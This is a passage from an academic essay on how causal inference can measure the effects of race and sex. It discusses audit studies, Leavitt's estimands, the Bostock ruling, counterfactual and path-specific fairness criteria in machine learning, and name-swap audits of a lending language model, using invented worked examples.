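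The inference from "unstable" to "not fully real" is more doubtful. In one of Tolbert's examples, a drug lowers blood pressure much more in younger patients than in older ones. The sensible response is to report the effect by age, without concluding that the group of all patients is in any way unreal. Instability is a strong reason not to generalise from one audit study to a whole society, whatever it implies about the reality of race.

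### Grouping people by effects

Whether race summarises its constituents consistently is partly a matter for data. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, describe the abstraction approach as "empirically untested" and apply a related method to three data sets. Causal feature learning works in the opposite direction from a theory of race. Instead of starting with categories, it puts two detailed states x₁ and x₂ in the same group if they have the same effect:

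P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂))

Groups formed in this way are consistent by construction. With the guild's original employer, the method would produce four groups: people with neither a licence nor tools, people with only tools, people with only a licence, and people with both. It would ignore attendance, and two of the groups would contain both members and non-members. So the method can identify what an employer responds to, but that need not be the social category. The groups could be different for a lender or a landlord.

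The method usually has only observed outcomes, so it relies on a theorem that two states with the same observed distribution of outcomes also have the same effects, apart from rare coincidences. Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous outcomes, such as income, by dividing them into ranges. In practice, a neural network estimates each person's distribution of outcomes, and a clustering program groups people with similar distributions.

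Huang and colleagues' clearest result comes from the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme that assigned places at random. Their software put most participants under 20 in the same group whether or not they had received training, which suggests that training made little difference to them. In a regression, training likewise had no detectable effect on the change in income among participants of below-average age, but it raised the gain by about $2,500 among older participants. The groups depended on the software's settings, however. When the researchers did not divide incomes into ranges, one of four groups consisted entirely of people without training. When they tried 13 different numbers of ranges, such a group appeared in only two cases.

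Their other data come from an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* or the *Washington Times*, and from records of neighbourhoods where lenders had once marked areas as risky. In the newspaper experiment, the program forms its groups from inputs that include gender, age and voting history. In the neighbourhood data, the inputs include the shares of Black, Asian and white residents. None of the three analyses builds race or gender out of its supposed constituents, so none tests the alignment that Mossé and colleagues need.

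A direct test would assign each person a race using the features that one theory of race lists, then check whether those features still help to predict the outcome among people of the same race. If they do, the alignment is inconsistent, and the size of the remaining differences shows by how much. The test is hard to run because few data sets record features such as a person's awareness of her ancestry or what her neighbours know of it, which Mills counts as part of race. An audit study could test a small part of the alignment by randomly varying names, universities and addresses on the same résumé and comparing the effects of the changes that are supposed to amount to a change of race.

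## Which features should change along with the category

In an audit study, a researcher can change the name, university and address on a résumé, separately or together, and must decide which of those changes make up a change of race. Studies of religion require a similar decision. In 2010 Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort reported that French employers responded less favourably to an applicant who appeared to be Muslim than to one who appeared to be Christian. Both applicants were of Senegalese origin, to separate religion from origin. The experiment therefore did not include the groups that the public argument in France is mostly about, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

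Leavitt uses the example to separate the question of which effect of a category a study should measure from the question of whether its design can measure that effect. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure. Leavitt argues that one randomised experiment can recover a family of estimands for race, and that choosing among them means taking a view of what a race is.

### What to hold equal

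Suppose prosecutors read arrest files and decide whether to bring charges. Let z be the race stated in the file (1 for Black, 0 for white), and let v be everything else in it, here the neighbourhood of the arrest and the prior record. Let ȳ(z, v) be the share of prosecutors who would bring charges on such a file.

The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white arrestees with the same profile and then averages over profiles:

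AEE = Σ_v [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] × ρ(v)

The weights ρ(v) add up to 1 and are the same for both races. The within-race effect gives each race its own weights:

AEWR = Σ_v ȳ(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ_v ȳ(0, v) × q₀(v)

Here q₁(v) is the share of Black arrestees who have profile v, and q₀(v) is the share of white arrestees who do. The other features now change along with race, as much as they differ between the races in the population that the researcher has in mind. A mixed effect holds some features, f, equal and lets the rest, u, vary by race:

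Mixed = Σ_f ρ(f) × [Σ_u ȳ(1, f, u) × q₁(u | f) − Σ_u ȳ(0, f, u) × q₀(u | f)]

Leavitt gives invented shares for the four profiles:

| Neighbourhood | Earlier record | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | Extensive | 60% | 5% |
| Disadvantaged | Short | 20% | 20% |
| Other | Extensive | 15% | 15% |
| Other | Short | 5% | 60% |

To get effects from these shares, we also need charging rates. Suppose that prosecutors charge 20% of white arrestees with a short record from a better-off neighbourhood. A disadvantaged neighbourhood adds 20 percentage points, an extensive record adds 20, and being Black adds 5. The table implies that 80% of Black arrestees and 25% of white ones come from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. This 55-point difference adds 0.55 × 20 = 11 points to the racial gap in charging. Extensive records, which 75% of Black arrestees and 20% of white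 ones have, add another 11.

| The comparison holds equal | Effect of race on charging |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood and record | 5 points |
| Record only | 16 points |
| Nothing | 27 points |

Someone who thinks a prosecutor may fairly consider a defendant's record but not their address has a reason to choose the 16 points. Health care researchers make such choices openly. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a racial disparity as a difference in the quality of care that does not come from access, clinical need or patients' preferences. Thomas McGuire and colleagues therefore held health equal between the races and let socioeconomic status differ.

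All three figures are causal effects, but a causal effect is not necessarily a measure of wrongdoing. In the invented university with two departments, the effect is 19 points, the raw gap, when nothing is held equal. It is 4 points, the natural direct effect, when all else is held equal and the departments are weighted by where women apply. Only a reader who held the committees responsible for where women apply would call the 19-point gap discrimination by the committees.

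### One experiment for all of them

The three figures for charging come from the same eight averages, one for each combination of race, neighbourhood and record. An experimenter who can estimate those eight averages can estimate every effect in the family by weighting them differently.

Leavitt requires every prosecutor to have the same chance of receiving each kind of file. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs got more files marked Black and were also more willing to charge, the average for those files would partly reflect who had read them. Race can still be related to the other features of the files. In one design, the experimenter marks a quarter of the files Black when the neighbourhood is better off and the record short, and three-quarters when the neighbourhood is disadvantaged and the record extensive. The averages for the eight kinds of file are still unbiased.

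Researchers usually go further and make race independent of everything else in the file to prevent confounding. Leavitt thinks "confounding" covers two different things here. A link between the files and the people who read them biases the estimates, whereas a link between race and neighbourhood within the files only affects which effect the researcher gets by taking the weights straight from the design. Researchers who remove both links choose the all-else-equal effect without noticing the choice. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed articles on conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles whose features vary at random. In 88% of the articles, every value of every feature had the same chance of appearing, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for this in the main text.

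The default has a drawback when the groups differ a lot. The two profiles that are common in both races, the middle rows of the table of shares, cover only 35% of each. A single set of weights therefore either excludes most people of both races or puts substantial weight on profiles that are rare in one of them.

### Two accents and two candidates

Leavitt tries the method on an experiment that Marques Zárate, Enrique Quezada-Llanes and Angel Armenta published in 2024. A national sample of Hispanic adults listened to a campaign speech by a fictional state representative. A written introduction named him either as Josh Martin, "who is White", or as Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". The speech was either all in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One actor made all the recordings, so the voice was the same under both introductions. Listeners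 rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1 that combined their intention to vote for him, trust, liking and the feeling that he would represent them.

To find out how real candidates speak, Leavitt used the three researchers' analysis of every Spanish-language advertisement for the US House of Representatives between 2010 and 2018. The analysis covers 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates.

| | American accent | Native accent |
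|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mean rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of Anglo campaigners | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic campaigners | 17% | 83% |

Pooling the 126 campaigners gives common weights of 0.48 for the American accent and 0.52 for the native one. The rest is arithmetic:

All else equal: (0.49 − 0.49) × 0.48 + (0.62 − 0.63) × 0.52 = −0.005

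Within race: (0.49 × 0.17 + 0.62 × 0.83) − (0.49 × 0.96 + 0.63 × 0.04) = 0.598 − 0.496 = 0.102

Leavitt reports the first estimand as −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03) and the second as 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). The same ratings therefore show no preference for the Hispanic candidate on the first estimand and a clear preference on the second.

That contrast holds only for the speeches with some Spanish in them. When the candidate spoke only English, Zárate and his co-authors found that listeners preferred Martínez with the language held equal. So an all-else-equal comparison can detect a preference for Hispanic candidates in this experiment, but it finds none when a few words of Spanish give listeners something else to judge by.

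Listeners also reported which race they perceived the candidate to be, so Leavitt can estimate the effect of perceived race. He divides the effect of the name and label on the ratings by their effect on the share of listeners who perceived a Hispanic candidate. The ratio is the average effect of perceived race on the ratings among listeners whose perception the label would change, provided that the label leads nobody to perceive the opposite of what it indicates and that listeners learn nothing else from it.

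In the English speeches, the label raised the share of listeners who perceived the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and the effect of that perception was 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20). With either Spanish accent, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The accent also weakened the label's effect on perceived ethnicity. When Josh Martin spoke native Spanish, 35% of listeners took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. When Josué Martínez spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35% took him to be white, compared with 6%.

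The researcher cannot choose which features change along with perceived race, because listeners infer those features themselves. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as markedly more foreign than typical white names, somewhat more working-class and less Republican. The 0.14 may therefore include responses to foreignness or presumed party as well as to race.

### Was it only the accent?

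The table supports the objection that the within-race effect of 0.10 comes entirely from the accent. If the candidate stays Anglo but speaks as Hispanic campaigners do, his average rating rises from 0.496 to 0.606. If we also change his name and label, it falls slightly, to 0.598. Listeners rewarded native Spanish just as much from Josh Martin, the Anglo candidate, as from a Hispanic one.

Leavitt accepts the arithmetic but replies that the accent may be part of the category. Scholars of Latino politics mostly treat language as part of being Hispanic, and an Anglo politician with native Spanish is an unusual member of his group, as the Senegalese Muslim was in the French study. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had taken the other side in 1993. Discussing an audit of employers that used Hispanic and Anglo job applicants, they wanted to hold accent equal to isolate discrimination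 against "Hispanics per se".

The listeners' mistakes give Leavitt's reply some support. When the accent did not fit the label, the share who mistook the candidate's race rose by 27 percentage points for Martin and 29 for Martínez. But the mistakes do not show why listeners liked native Spanish. A listener who enjoys hearing Spanish spoken well, and does not care who speaks it, would give the same four ratings.

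The within-race effect also depends on the politicians. If half the Anglo campaigners had spoken with a native accent, their average would have been 0.56 and the effect would have been about 0.04, with no change in the voters. A party that wants to know how well its Hispanic candidates will do with these voters should use the within-race effect, because those candidates will campaign with their own accents. But the effect is weak evidence that voters favour their own group unless one has already decided that rewarding the accent is a way of rewarding the group.

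### Descent and the thick account of race

Leavitt's family of effects requires every combination of race and profile to be possible. Guild membership does not meet the equivalent condition. To show that race does, Leavitt relies on the claim that actual or presumed descent determines membership, regardless of a person's address or record. Leavitt adapts Sen and Wasow's metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks, so that the attributes are the sticks and membership is the string that ties them together.

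Some thick constructionists may be able to accept this, given the distinction between the individual level and the kind level. Descent could decide who belongs to a race, while the social position of the whole group helps make it a race. Haslanger's definition of race has this form, because it does not require every member of a subordinate group to be poor. Leavitt reads Hu the same way, because Hu describes people as marking racial categories by "phenotype and supposed ancestry".

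Haslanger's definition of a woman, by contrast, makes each woman's own subordination a condition of membership. A file describing a woman in Haslanger's sense who suffered no subordination would be contradictory. Taylor's account of race raises a similar problem if a person's own employment and housing help determine that person's race. So thick constructionists who put the social facts at the kind level can use Leavitt's method, but not all thick constructionists can.

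The words "actual or presumed" cause a further difficulty. Actual descent does not depend on how someone speaks, but people presume descent partly from speech, as the candidate's listeners did. If presumed descent makes someone Hispanic in a society, then accent and membership in the category are not independent, and the researcher can pair them freely only where a document explicitly states the race.

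Leavitt also leaves open which features should change along with race. The method takes the list of features as given, so researchers cannot use it to decide whether to include accent but not musical taste. It does make the consequences of each choice easy to calculate.

### Bostock v. Clayton County

Courts face the same choice in cases about a single employee. Gerald Bostock lost his job with Clayton County, Georgia, after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire someone because of sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law protects gay and transgender employees.

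Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used a counterfactual test that changes one thing and checks whether the outcome changes. He imagined two employees, a man and a woman, alike in every relevant way, including that both are attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference.

Justice Samuel Alito answered in dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation, and that this is the difference the employer cares about. He compared all four possible employees:

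| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Dismissed | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Dismissed |

The employer dismisses both a gay man and a lesbian, who share an attraction to their own sex. If we hold that attraction fixed and change the gay man into a woman, we get a lesbian, so on Alito's comparison sex makes no difference to the dismissal.

Both comparisons change sex and hold "everything else" equal. They give different results because it is impossible to change sex while holding both attraction to men and attraction to one's own sex equal. Sex and the sex of the people someone is attracted to jointly determine sexual orientation, just as the three features determine guild membership. A graph that included sexual orientation and both features that determine it would violate independent fixability, and evidence about the employer could not show which of the three variables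 to leave out.

In a further argument, Gorsuch imagined an application form with a box for gay applicants to tick, and pointed out that nobody could write instructions for filling it in without using words such as "man", "woman" or "sex". This argument depends on a constitutive relation because it is about what sexual orientation is, although the majority presented its test as a matter of cause and effect. He also argued that an employer can discriminate by sex without learning any applicant's sex, just as an employer who rejected everyone who ticked a single box for "Black or Catholic" would be breaking the law without knowing which of the two any applicant was.

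Averaging the effect of sex across employees would hide the dispute. Suppose an employer dismisses employees attracted to their own sex, and equal numbers of employees are attracted to men and to women. Being a man leads to dismissal among employees attracted to men and prevents it among those attracted to women, so the average all-else-equal effect of sex is zero. Gorsuch rejected this averaging because the statute protects each individual. In his view, an employer who dismisses a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine has broken the law twice.

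Justice Brett Kavanaugh also dissented, arguing that ordinary speakers do not understand being fired for being gay as being fired because of sex, even if a literal reading of the words might suggest it. He thought the change was up to Congress. His argument makes the choice of comparison depend on usage and sets aside the counterfactual test.

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (2020), reject the kind of test that Gorsuch and Alito both applied. They argue that sex is a social category made up partly of norms about how men and women should live, so changing a person's sex while holding everything else equal would not be a change of that category. Their test is whether those norms explain the treatment. An employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men is enforcing the norm that men should be attracted to women,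 and so treats him worse because of his sex. In the terms of causal abstraction, this is closer to norm discrimination than to attribute discrimination.

Their account reaches the majority's result without having to decide whether attraction to men or attraction to one's own sex stays fixed, but it has to say which norms make up a sex. In most societies, the norm that men should be attracted to women is plausibly one of them. But an employer who expects men to wear ties is also enforcing a norm about men, and many people who agree with *Bostock* would hesitate to forbid that. So instead of disagreeing about what to hold equal, people would disagree about which norms are part of the category and which of those an employer may enforce.

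### A man and a woman in skirts

Clothes raise the problem again for audit studies in person. Suppose that researchers send an actor and an actress to interviews for the same job, both in skirts. It resembles the interview in identical dresses that Kohler-Hausmann described, and it satisfies the demand to hold clothing equal. Some invented figures for the share of interviews that lead to an offer show what could happen:

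| | In a skirt | In trousers |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 40% |
| Man | 10% | 50% |

The woman is ahead by 30 points when both candidates wear skirts, and the man is ahead by 10 when both wear trousers. An all-else-equal effect that weights the two outfits equally therefore favours the woman by 10 points, which a researcher might report as discrimination against men. But almost no man goes to an interview in a skirt. If all the men wear trousers and the women wear either, the within-sex effect favours the man by 10 points.

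As in *Bostock*, "the same clothes" can mean the same garment or clothes that conform equally to what interviewers expect. The actor and the actress in skirts match in the first sense, but he would have to wear trousers to match her in the second. Comparing them in skirts is a bad test of whether the employer prefers men, since it mostly measures the response to a man who has broken a dress rule, but it is a good test of whether the employer enforces that rule only against men. On Gorsuch's reasoning, such an employer treats the man worse because of his sex. The researchers cannot determine from the figures which of these questions to ask.

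### Can the choice avoid a view of injustice?

Hu's *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* (2026), in the *Journal of Philosophy*, connects the choice of comparison with moral judgment. Leavitt counts it among the works that deny that anyone can study the effects of race separately from normative questions, and cites it for the idea that the choice can depend on which differences between groups are invidious and which are benign. In *Equality, Identity, and Causality*, a talk for the Joint Quantitative Brownbag, Hu argues that nobody can say in purely causal terms whether something is disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people worse because of race, sex or a similar category.

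An older dispute about police data shows why Hu distrusts purely technical answers. One group of researchers argued that because biased policing can affect which encounters enter the records, standard methods give wrong estimates of the effect of race, and so of discrimination. Another group replied that the methods could still work if further facts about the data made up for the bias. In *Law Liberation and Causal Inference*, published by the LPE Project, Hu treats such causal frameworks as a way for the law to avoid the moral dispute about what discrimination is. Even if both groups are right about the mathematics, they may not have addressed whether an otherwise fair response to someone who was stopped unfairly counts as fair.

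The moral judgment is explicit in a legal example. American courts do not allow the Virginia Military Institute to use sex to predict whether someone has the will and capacity to succeed there, but they do allow different physical training requirements for men and women. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes that courts ask why sex predicts a trait and presume that using sex is forbidden if the likely reason is past injustice. The principle concerns when an institution may classify by sex, but a researcher could adapt it by letting features that differ between groups because of past injustice change along with the category and holding the rest fixed.

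Leavitt replies to Hu that choosing an estimand and judging whether an experiment recovers it are separate decisions, which look like one because researchers make them in a single step. The choice of estimand can rest on moral grounds, and often does. Once it is fixed, whether an experiment recovers it depends on random assignment and arithmetic. The candidate experiment supports this up to a point. Two people who disagree about whether accent is part of being Hispanic can use the same four ratings and check each other's calculations. If their moral views were part of the ratings themselves, neither could learn from the other's work.

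Keeping the questions apart also makes it harder to hide the choice of which features change with the category. Leavitt suggests reporting several effects side by side, so readers can see how much a finding of discrimination depends on one's view of the category. The prosecutors with gaps of 5, 16 and 27 points would look very different if a report gave only the 5-point gap. Weinberger, who also treats the choice of signals as partly moral, takes a compatible position.

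Choosing which features to hold equal does not always require a view of injustice. A party strategist who wants to forecast votes has a practical reason to prefer the within-race effect, and a psychologist who wants to know whether voters respond to the label itself has a scientific reason to hold accent equal. But calling the result discrimination implies that the treatment was wrong, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann seem right that a test for discrimination needs an account of both what race is and what fair treatment is. Leavitt does not deny this.

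The separation is also less clean in practice than in the formulas. Zárate and his co-authors varied language and race, so nobody can use their data to find out what would happen if the candidate's wealth or religion changed as well. Researchers' choices of what to vary or record already reflect a view of what might matter. The problem is worse outside experiments, because no one assigns neighbourhoods or arrest records at random. Leavitt's proofs depend on random assignment, so extending the estimands to ordinary records would require other assumptions, including some about how people came to be in those records.

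## What this means for causal fairness criteria

Leavitt's estimands require an experimenter who assigns files at random, but a bank that wants to know whether its lending software is fair usually has only its own records. Since 2017, computer scientists have proposed criteria that combine such records with a causal graph in which race or sex is a variable with outgoing arrows.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) examines two causal graphs, taken from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, that can produce the same data. In one, race affects the prediction only through a variable that people might accept as a fair basis for it, while in the other, race also affects the prediction by another path. No statistic computed from the data can distinguish the two graphs, so whether one judges the prediction fair depends on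 which graph one believes.

### One loan application

Suppose that a lender rates each postcode from 0 to 100 by how well earlier borrowers there repaid. An applicant's score is her income in thousands of dollars plus half the rating of her area, and the lender accepts scores above 75. Let A be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. The invented equations are:

area rating = 60 − 20A + N₁

income = 20 − 6A + 0.5 × area rating + N₂

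score = income + 0.5 × area rating

The noise terms N₁ and N₂ average zero. White applicants have an average score of 80 and Black applicants 54, although the lender never looks at race. The 26-point gap comes from three paths:

| Path | Points |
|---|---|
| race → income → score | 6 |
| race → postcode → income → score | 10 |
| race → postcode → score | 10 |

Dana is Black, lives in an area rated 50 and earns $44,000. Her score is 44 + 25 = 69, so the lender turns her down.

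### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. For a predictor Ŷ, a protected attribute A, other observed features X and unobserved background factors U, they require that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the calculation replaces the equation for A with the value a′. It takes three steps:

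1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from what we know about the person. An average Black applicant lives in an area rated 40, so Dana's N₁ is 10. The model predicts an income of 39 for a Black applicant in her area, so her N₂ is 5.
2. **Action** sets A to 0 and leaves the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything else with Dana's own noise terms. Her area rating becomes 70, her income 60 and her score 95.

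The lender would have accepted her, so its score is not counterfactually fair. A score that used only N₁ and N₂ would be counterfactually fair, because race causes neither. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its criterion by predicting first-year grades for 21,790 students surveyed at 163 American law schools. The paper assumed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and entrance exam scores, so no observed feature was safe to use. One of its models therefore estimated each student's underlying "knowledge" and predicted grades from that. That model's typical error was 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used every feature, including race and sex. The test could not show that the estimate measures knowledge, because the experiment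 took the causal model as given.

Researchers still use the method. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) constructs counterfactual borrowers with the same three steps, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the criterion from single predictions to sets of predictions.

### Proxies, resolving variables and paths

Counterfactual fairness treats the whole 26-point gap as unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed two ways of counting less of it. One uses resolving variables, which race influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If income is resolving, only the direct path from postcode to the score is a problem. The lender can remove that path by scoring applicants on income alone, which leaves a gap of 16 points.

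A proxy is a variable that race influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a name or, here, the postcode. A predictor R avoids proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

One more point of area rating raises the score by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through income. To cancel both effects, the lender must subtract half the area rating from income, which leaves a six-point gap. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy because they find interventions on race or gender "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", especially for individuals.

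Path-specific criteria let a modeller judge each path separately. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive variable along certain causal pathways, and constrain a model during training to keep this effect small or absent. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the approach to individuals. If only the path from postcode straight to the score is unfair, Dana's score must use the area rating she would have had as a white woman, 70, and her actual income, 44. Her score is then 79, enough for the loan. The calculation uses two area ratings for her, because her income still depends on her actual one. The criterion becomes counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair (*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2022).

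### If the postcode is part of race

On Taylor's account, housing partly constitutes a person's race. The arrow from race to postcode is then partly definitional, and each causal fairness criterion fails at a different point.

The first problem for counterfactual fairness is the abduction step. It divides Dana's area rating into 40 points for being Black and 10 of her own, which assumes that her race is a separate cause of where she lives. The action step is less of a problem, because on either view a change of race may bring a change of area. But the equation allows only one way of making the change. If Dana were white and still lived in an area rated 50, she would earn 50 and score 75, one point short of the loan. If her area changed as the equation says, she would score 95. Setting her race is therefore an ambiguous intervention, and the two versions lead to different verdicts.

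The proxy criterion does not require changing anyone's race, but the lender needs race to estimate how much a postcode adds to income. The correct figure, 0.5, comes from comparing people of the same race in different areas. If postcode is part of race, it is unclear what it means to hold race fixed while changing the postcode. A lender who ignores race and compares incomes across areas gets a different figure. If half the applicants are Black and area ratings have a standard deviation of 10 within each race, that figure is 0.65, and the lender subtracts too much. The gap in scores then falls to three points instead of six, but only because the lender has overestimated the effect of postcodes.

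Path-specific criteria depend most on the difference between causes and constituents. If race causes postcode, race indirectly affects the decisions of a lender who uses postcodes, and the lender could defend the practice as a business necessity. If postcode is part of race, the same lender is responding directly to part of race. The ten points then fall into a different legal category, even though the software and the loan decisions are the same.

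The problem is less serious for a thick constructionist who puts housing at the kind level. If descent determines whether Dana is Black, her race and her postcode can vary separately, and all three calculations make sense when applied to her alone. The calculations would be unreliable only as forecasts of a society without the present pattern of housing.

### The category in Plečko and Bareinboim's model

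Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, try to bring these criteria into one framework. They want to divide an observed disparity among the mechanisms that produce it, so that a court can see which parts a business necessity would excuse. Their standard fairness model asks a modeller to sort all variables into four groups:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, confounders that X does not influence
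- W, mediators that X may influence
- Y, the outcome

They treat the protected attribute as an ordinary variable. In their version of the Berkeley example, a random draw determines each applicant's sex, and an intervention replaces that draw with a fixed value. They acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a simplification, but they do not discuss whether it is separate from the variables in the other groups.

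Their examples of confounders include postcode. In the loan example, if postcode is in W, the whole gap of 26 points is an effect of race. If postcode is in Z, race and postcode are associated through some shared background cause. Race then has an effect of only six points, through income, and the other 20 count as spurious. Kusner and colleagues instead drew an arrow from race to location in an example about predictive policing, where segregated housing makes a person's location depend on race.

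Plečko and Bareinboim stress that a missing arrow is an assumption. Placing postcode among the confounders (Z) therefore assumes that race (X) has no causal effect on where Americans live, which is a strong claim. If postcode partly constitutes race, it belongs with neither the confounders nor the mediators (W), because both groups consist of variables distinct from X.

### An incoherent theory of race?

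Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual fairness can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are. They consider the main theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is no race to set to another value. Constructivists such as Haslanger keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that a model can vary race separately from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be left with the view that race is a biological attribute, which they regard as outdated and harmful.

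This overlooks thin constructionism, according to which a lender might have treated Dana differently if her appearance and ancestry had been different. Thick constructionists think that view is false, but it is coherent and not a form of biological essentialism.

Their other objection holds on any theory of race. To judge whether Nora, a Latina applicant, would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, someone must decide which imagined situations are similar enough to the real one. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and so build different models. Dana's scores of 75 and 95 illustrate this, since each comes from a reasonable choice of what to keep the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart want modellers to answer a list of questions before they start, including which theory of race they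 have adopted, whom they consulted about it and what a random variable for race leaves out.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) goes further and excludes race from its analysis, because the assumption of ignorability seemed wrong at every stage. Ignorability means roughly that nothing unmeasured connects a person's race with the outcome.

### Why keep the category in the graph

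Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They call it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. They also describe causal models as provisional conjectures and suggest making a predictor approximately fair under several competing models at once.

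An example from "Counterfactual Fairness" shows why an insurer might include race in its pricing model. The insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them and have more accidents. People of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, so an insurer that ignores race will overcharge them. In a linear model, an insurer that includes race can separate the effect of race on car choice from the effect of aggression, and charge only for aggression. Hardly anyone would say that a taste for red cars is part of what a race is, so constitution does not invalidate the calculation.

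The defence is reasonable where the specific interventions behind the shorthand would have similar effects, which a modeller can check. They do not for Dana, so reporting a range from 75 to 95 is more honest than reporting either number. For the average gap of 26 points, a model with race as a cause may still be a useful approximation, because the total is the same whether postcode changes as an effect of race or as part of it. The split between 6, 10 and 10 depends heavily on that distinction. Criteria that treat some paths as acceptable are therefore harder to defend as approximations than counterfactual fairness is, although many people find their moral judgments more sensible.

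### Swapping the name in front of a language model

An auditor can test the software without the graph, as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. If a bank uses a language model to screen applications, the auditor can submit Dana's file many times, half of them under a name typical of white applicants, and compare the results. She could also state the race outright to remove doubts about what a name suggests. A language model is easier to test than a set of employers because the same model can process every version, so differences between evaluators cannot distort the comparison.

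The swap holds fixed everything else in the file. To see what this means, suppose that the model happens to score people exactly as the lender in the example does:

| What the auditor changes in Dana's file | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 |
| Name | 69 |
| Name and area rating | 79 |
| Name, area rating and income | 95 |

A name swap shows no difference, while counterfactual fairness shows a difference of 26 points. Both results are correct, because the swap measures only whether the model responds to the name. Kusner and colleagues describe experiments with names as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what perceiving race involves. If a postcode is part of what makes an application look Black, the swap leaves that sign of race unchanged.

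Finding a gap after a name swap is good evidence that the model responds to names, but finding no gap does not show that the model is fair. An auditor can easily report all the rows because she writes the files herself and can fill every combination.

### Dividing people into groups

Another option is to look for an existing gap between groups and ask which practical measure would narrow it most, instead of asking what would happen if people belonged to another group. Bynum and colleagues take this approach. They treat a social category as a partition, a way of dividing people into groups, so they need not assume that the members of a group have anything in common.

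They illustrate the method with 490 public schools in New York in 2017–18. In this hypothetical case, the government can pay for calculus teachers at 100 schools to raise the share of students who take a college entrance exam. That share was about 25% among Black, Hispanic and American Indian students and 40% among Asian students. Students can take courses at the five nearest schools, so a teacher at one school also affects students at others. The measure of disparity adds up the gaps between the groups. A computer then searches for the best set of 100 schools.

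They compared the result with an earlier method by Kusner and others, which treats a school's racial make-up as a cause. That method maximises the total share of students who take the exam, but limits how much more a school may gain than it would have with a different racial make-up.

| How the 100 schools are chosen | Disparity | Black students | White students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
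| No new teachers | 1.429 | | | |
| Smallest disparity | 1.386 | +1.76% | +0.42% | +0.66% |
| Smallest disparity, no group worse off | 1.394 | +1.78% | +0.74% | +0.85% |
| Largest total, race as a cause | 1.435 | +1.20% | +1.46% | +0.95% |

The percentages are changes in the expected share of students who take the exam. Choosing schools to reduce disparity reduced it by only 3%, and students of two or more races lost 1.35% until the researchers disallowed such losses. The method with race as a cause raised the total most but slightly increased the disparity. These results differ partly because the methods have different goals, so the comparison does not show that putting race in the graph makes a policy worse. The figures also come from a fitted model, and Bynum and colleagues leave the question of its accuracy for later work.

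The partition method can help a school board or a bank decide what to do, such as which branches should offer help with deposits. It does not explain why the gap exists, and it cannot show whether a particular lender discriminated. Its users must also still choose the categories. When Bynum and colleagues divided students by gender as well as race, the method selected noticeably different schools.

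### Measuring the places people live in

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026), including Kasirzadeh and Spirtes, argue that fairness research should look at the conditions around people. By their definition, a social determinant describes a context many people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school. Social forces such as investment must shape how the determinant varies from place to place. If it is an average over people, the group's boundaries must not depend on the characteristics being averaged.

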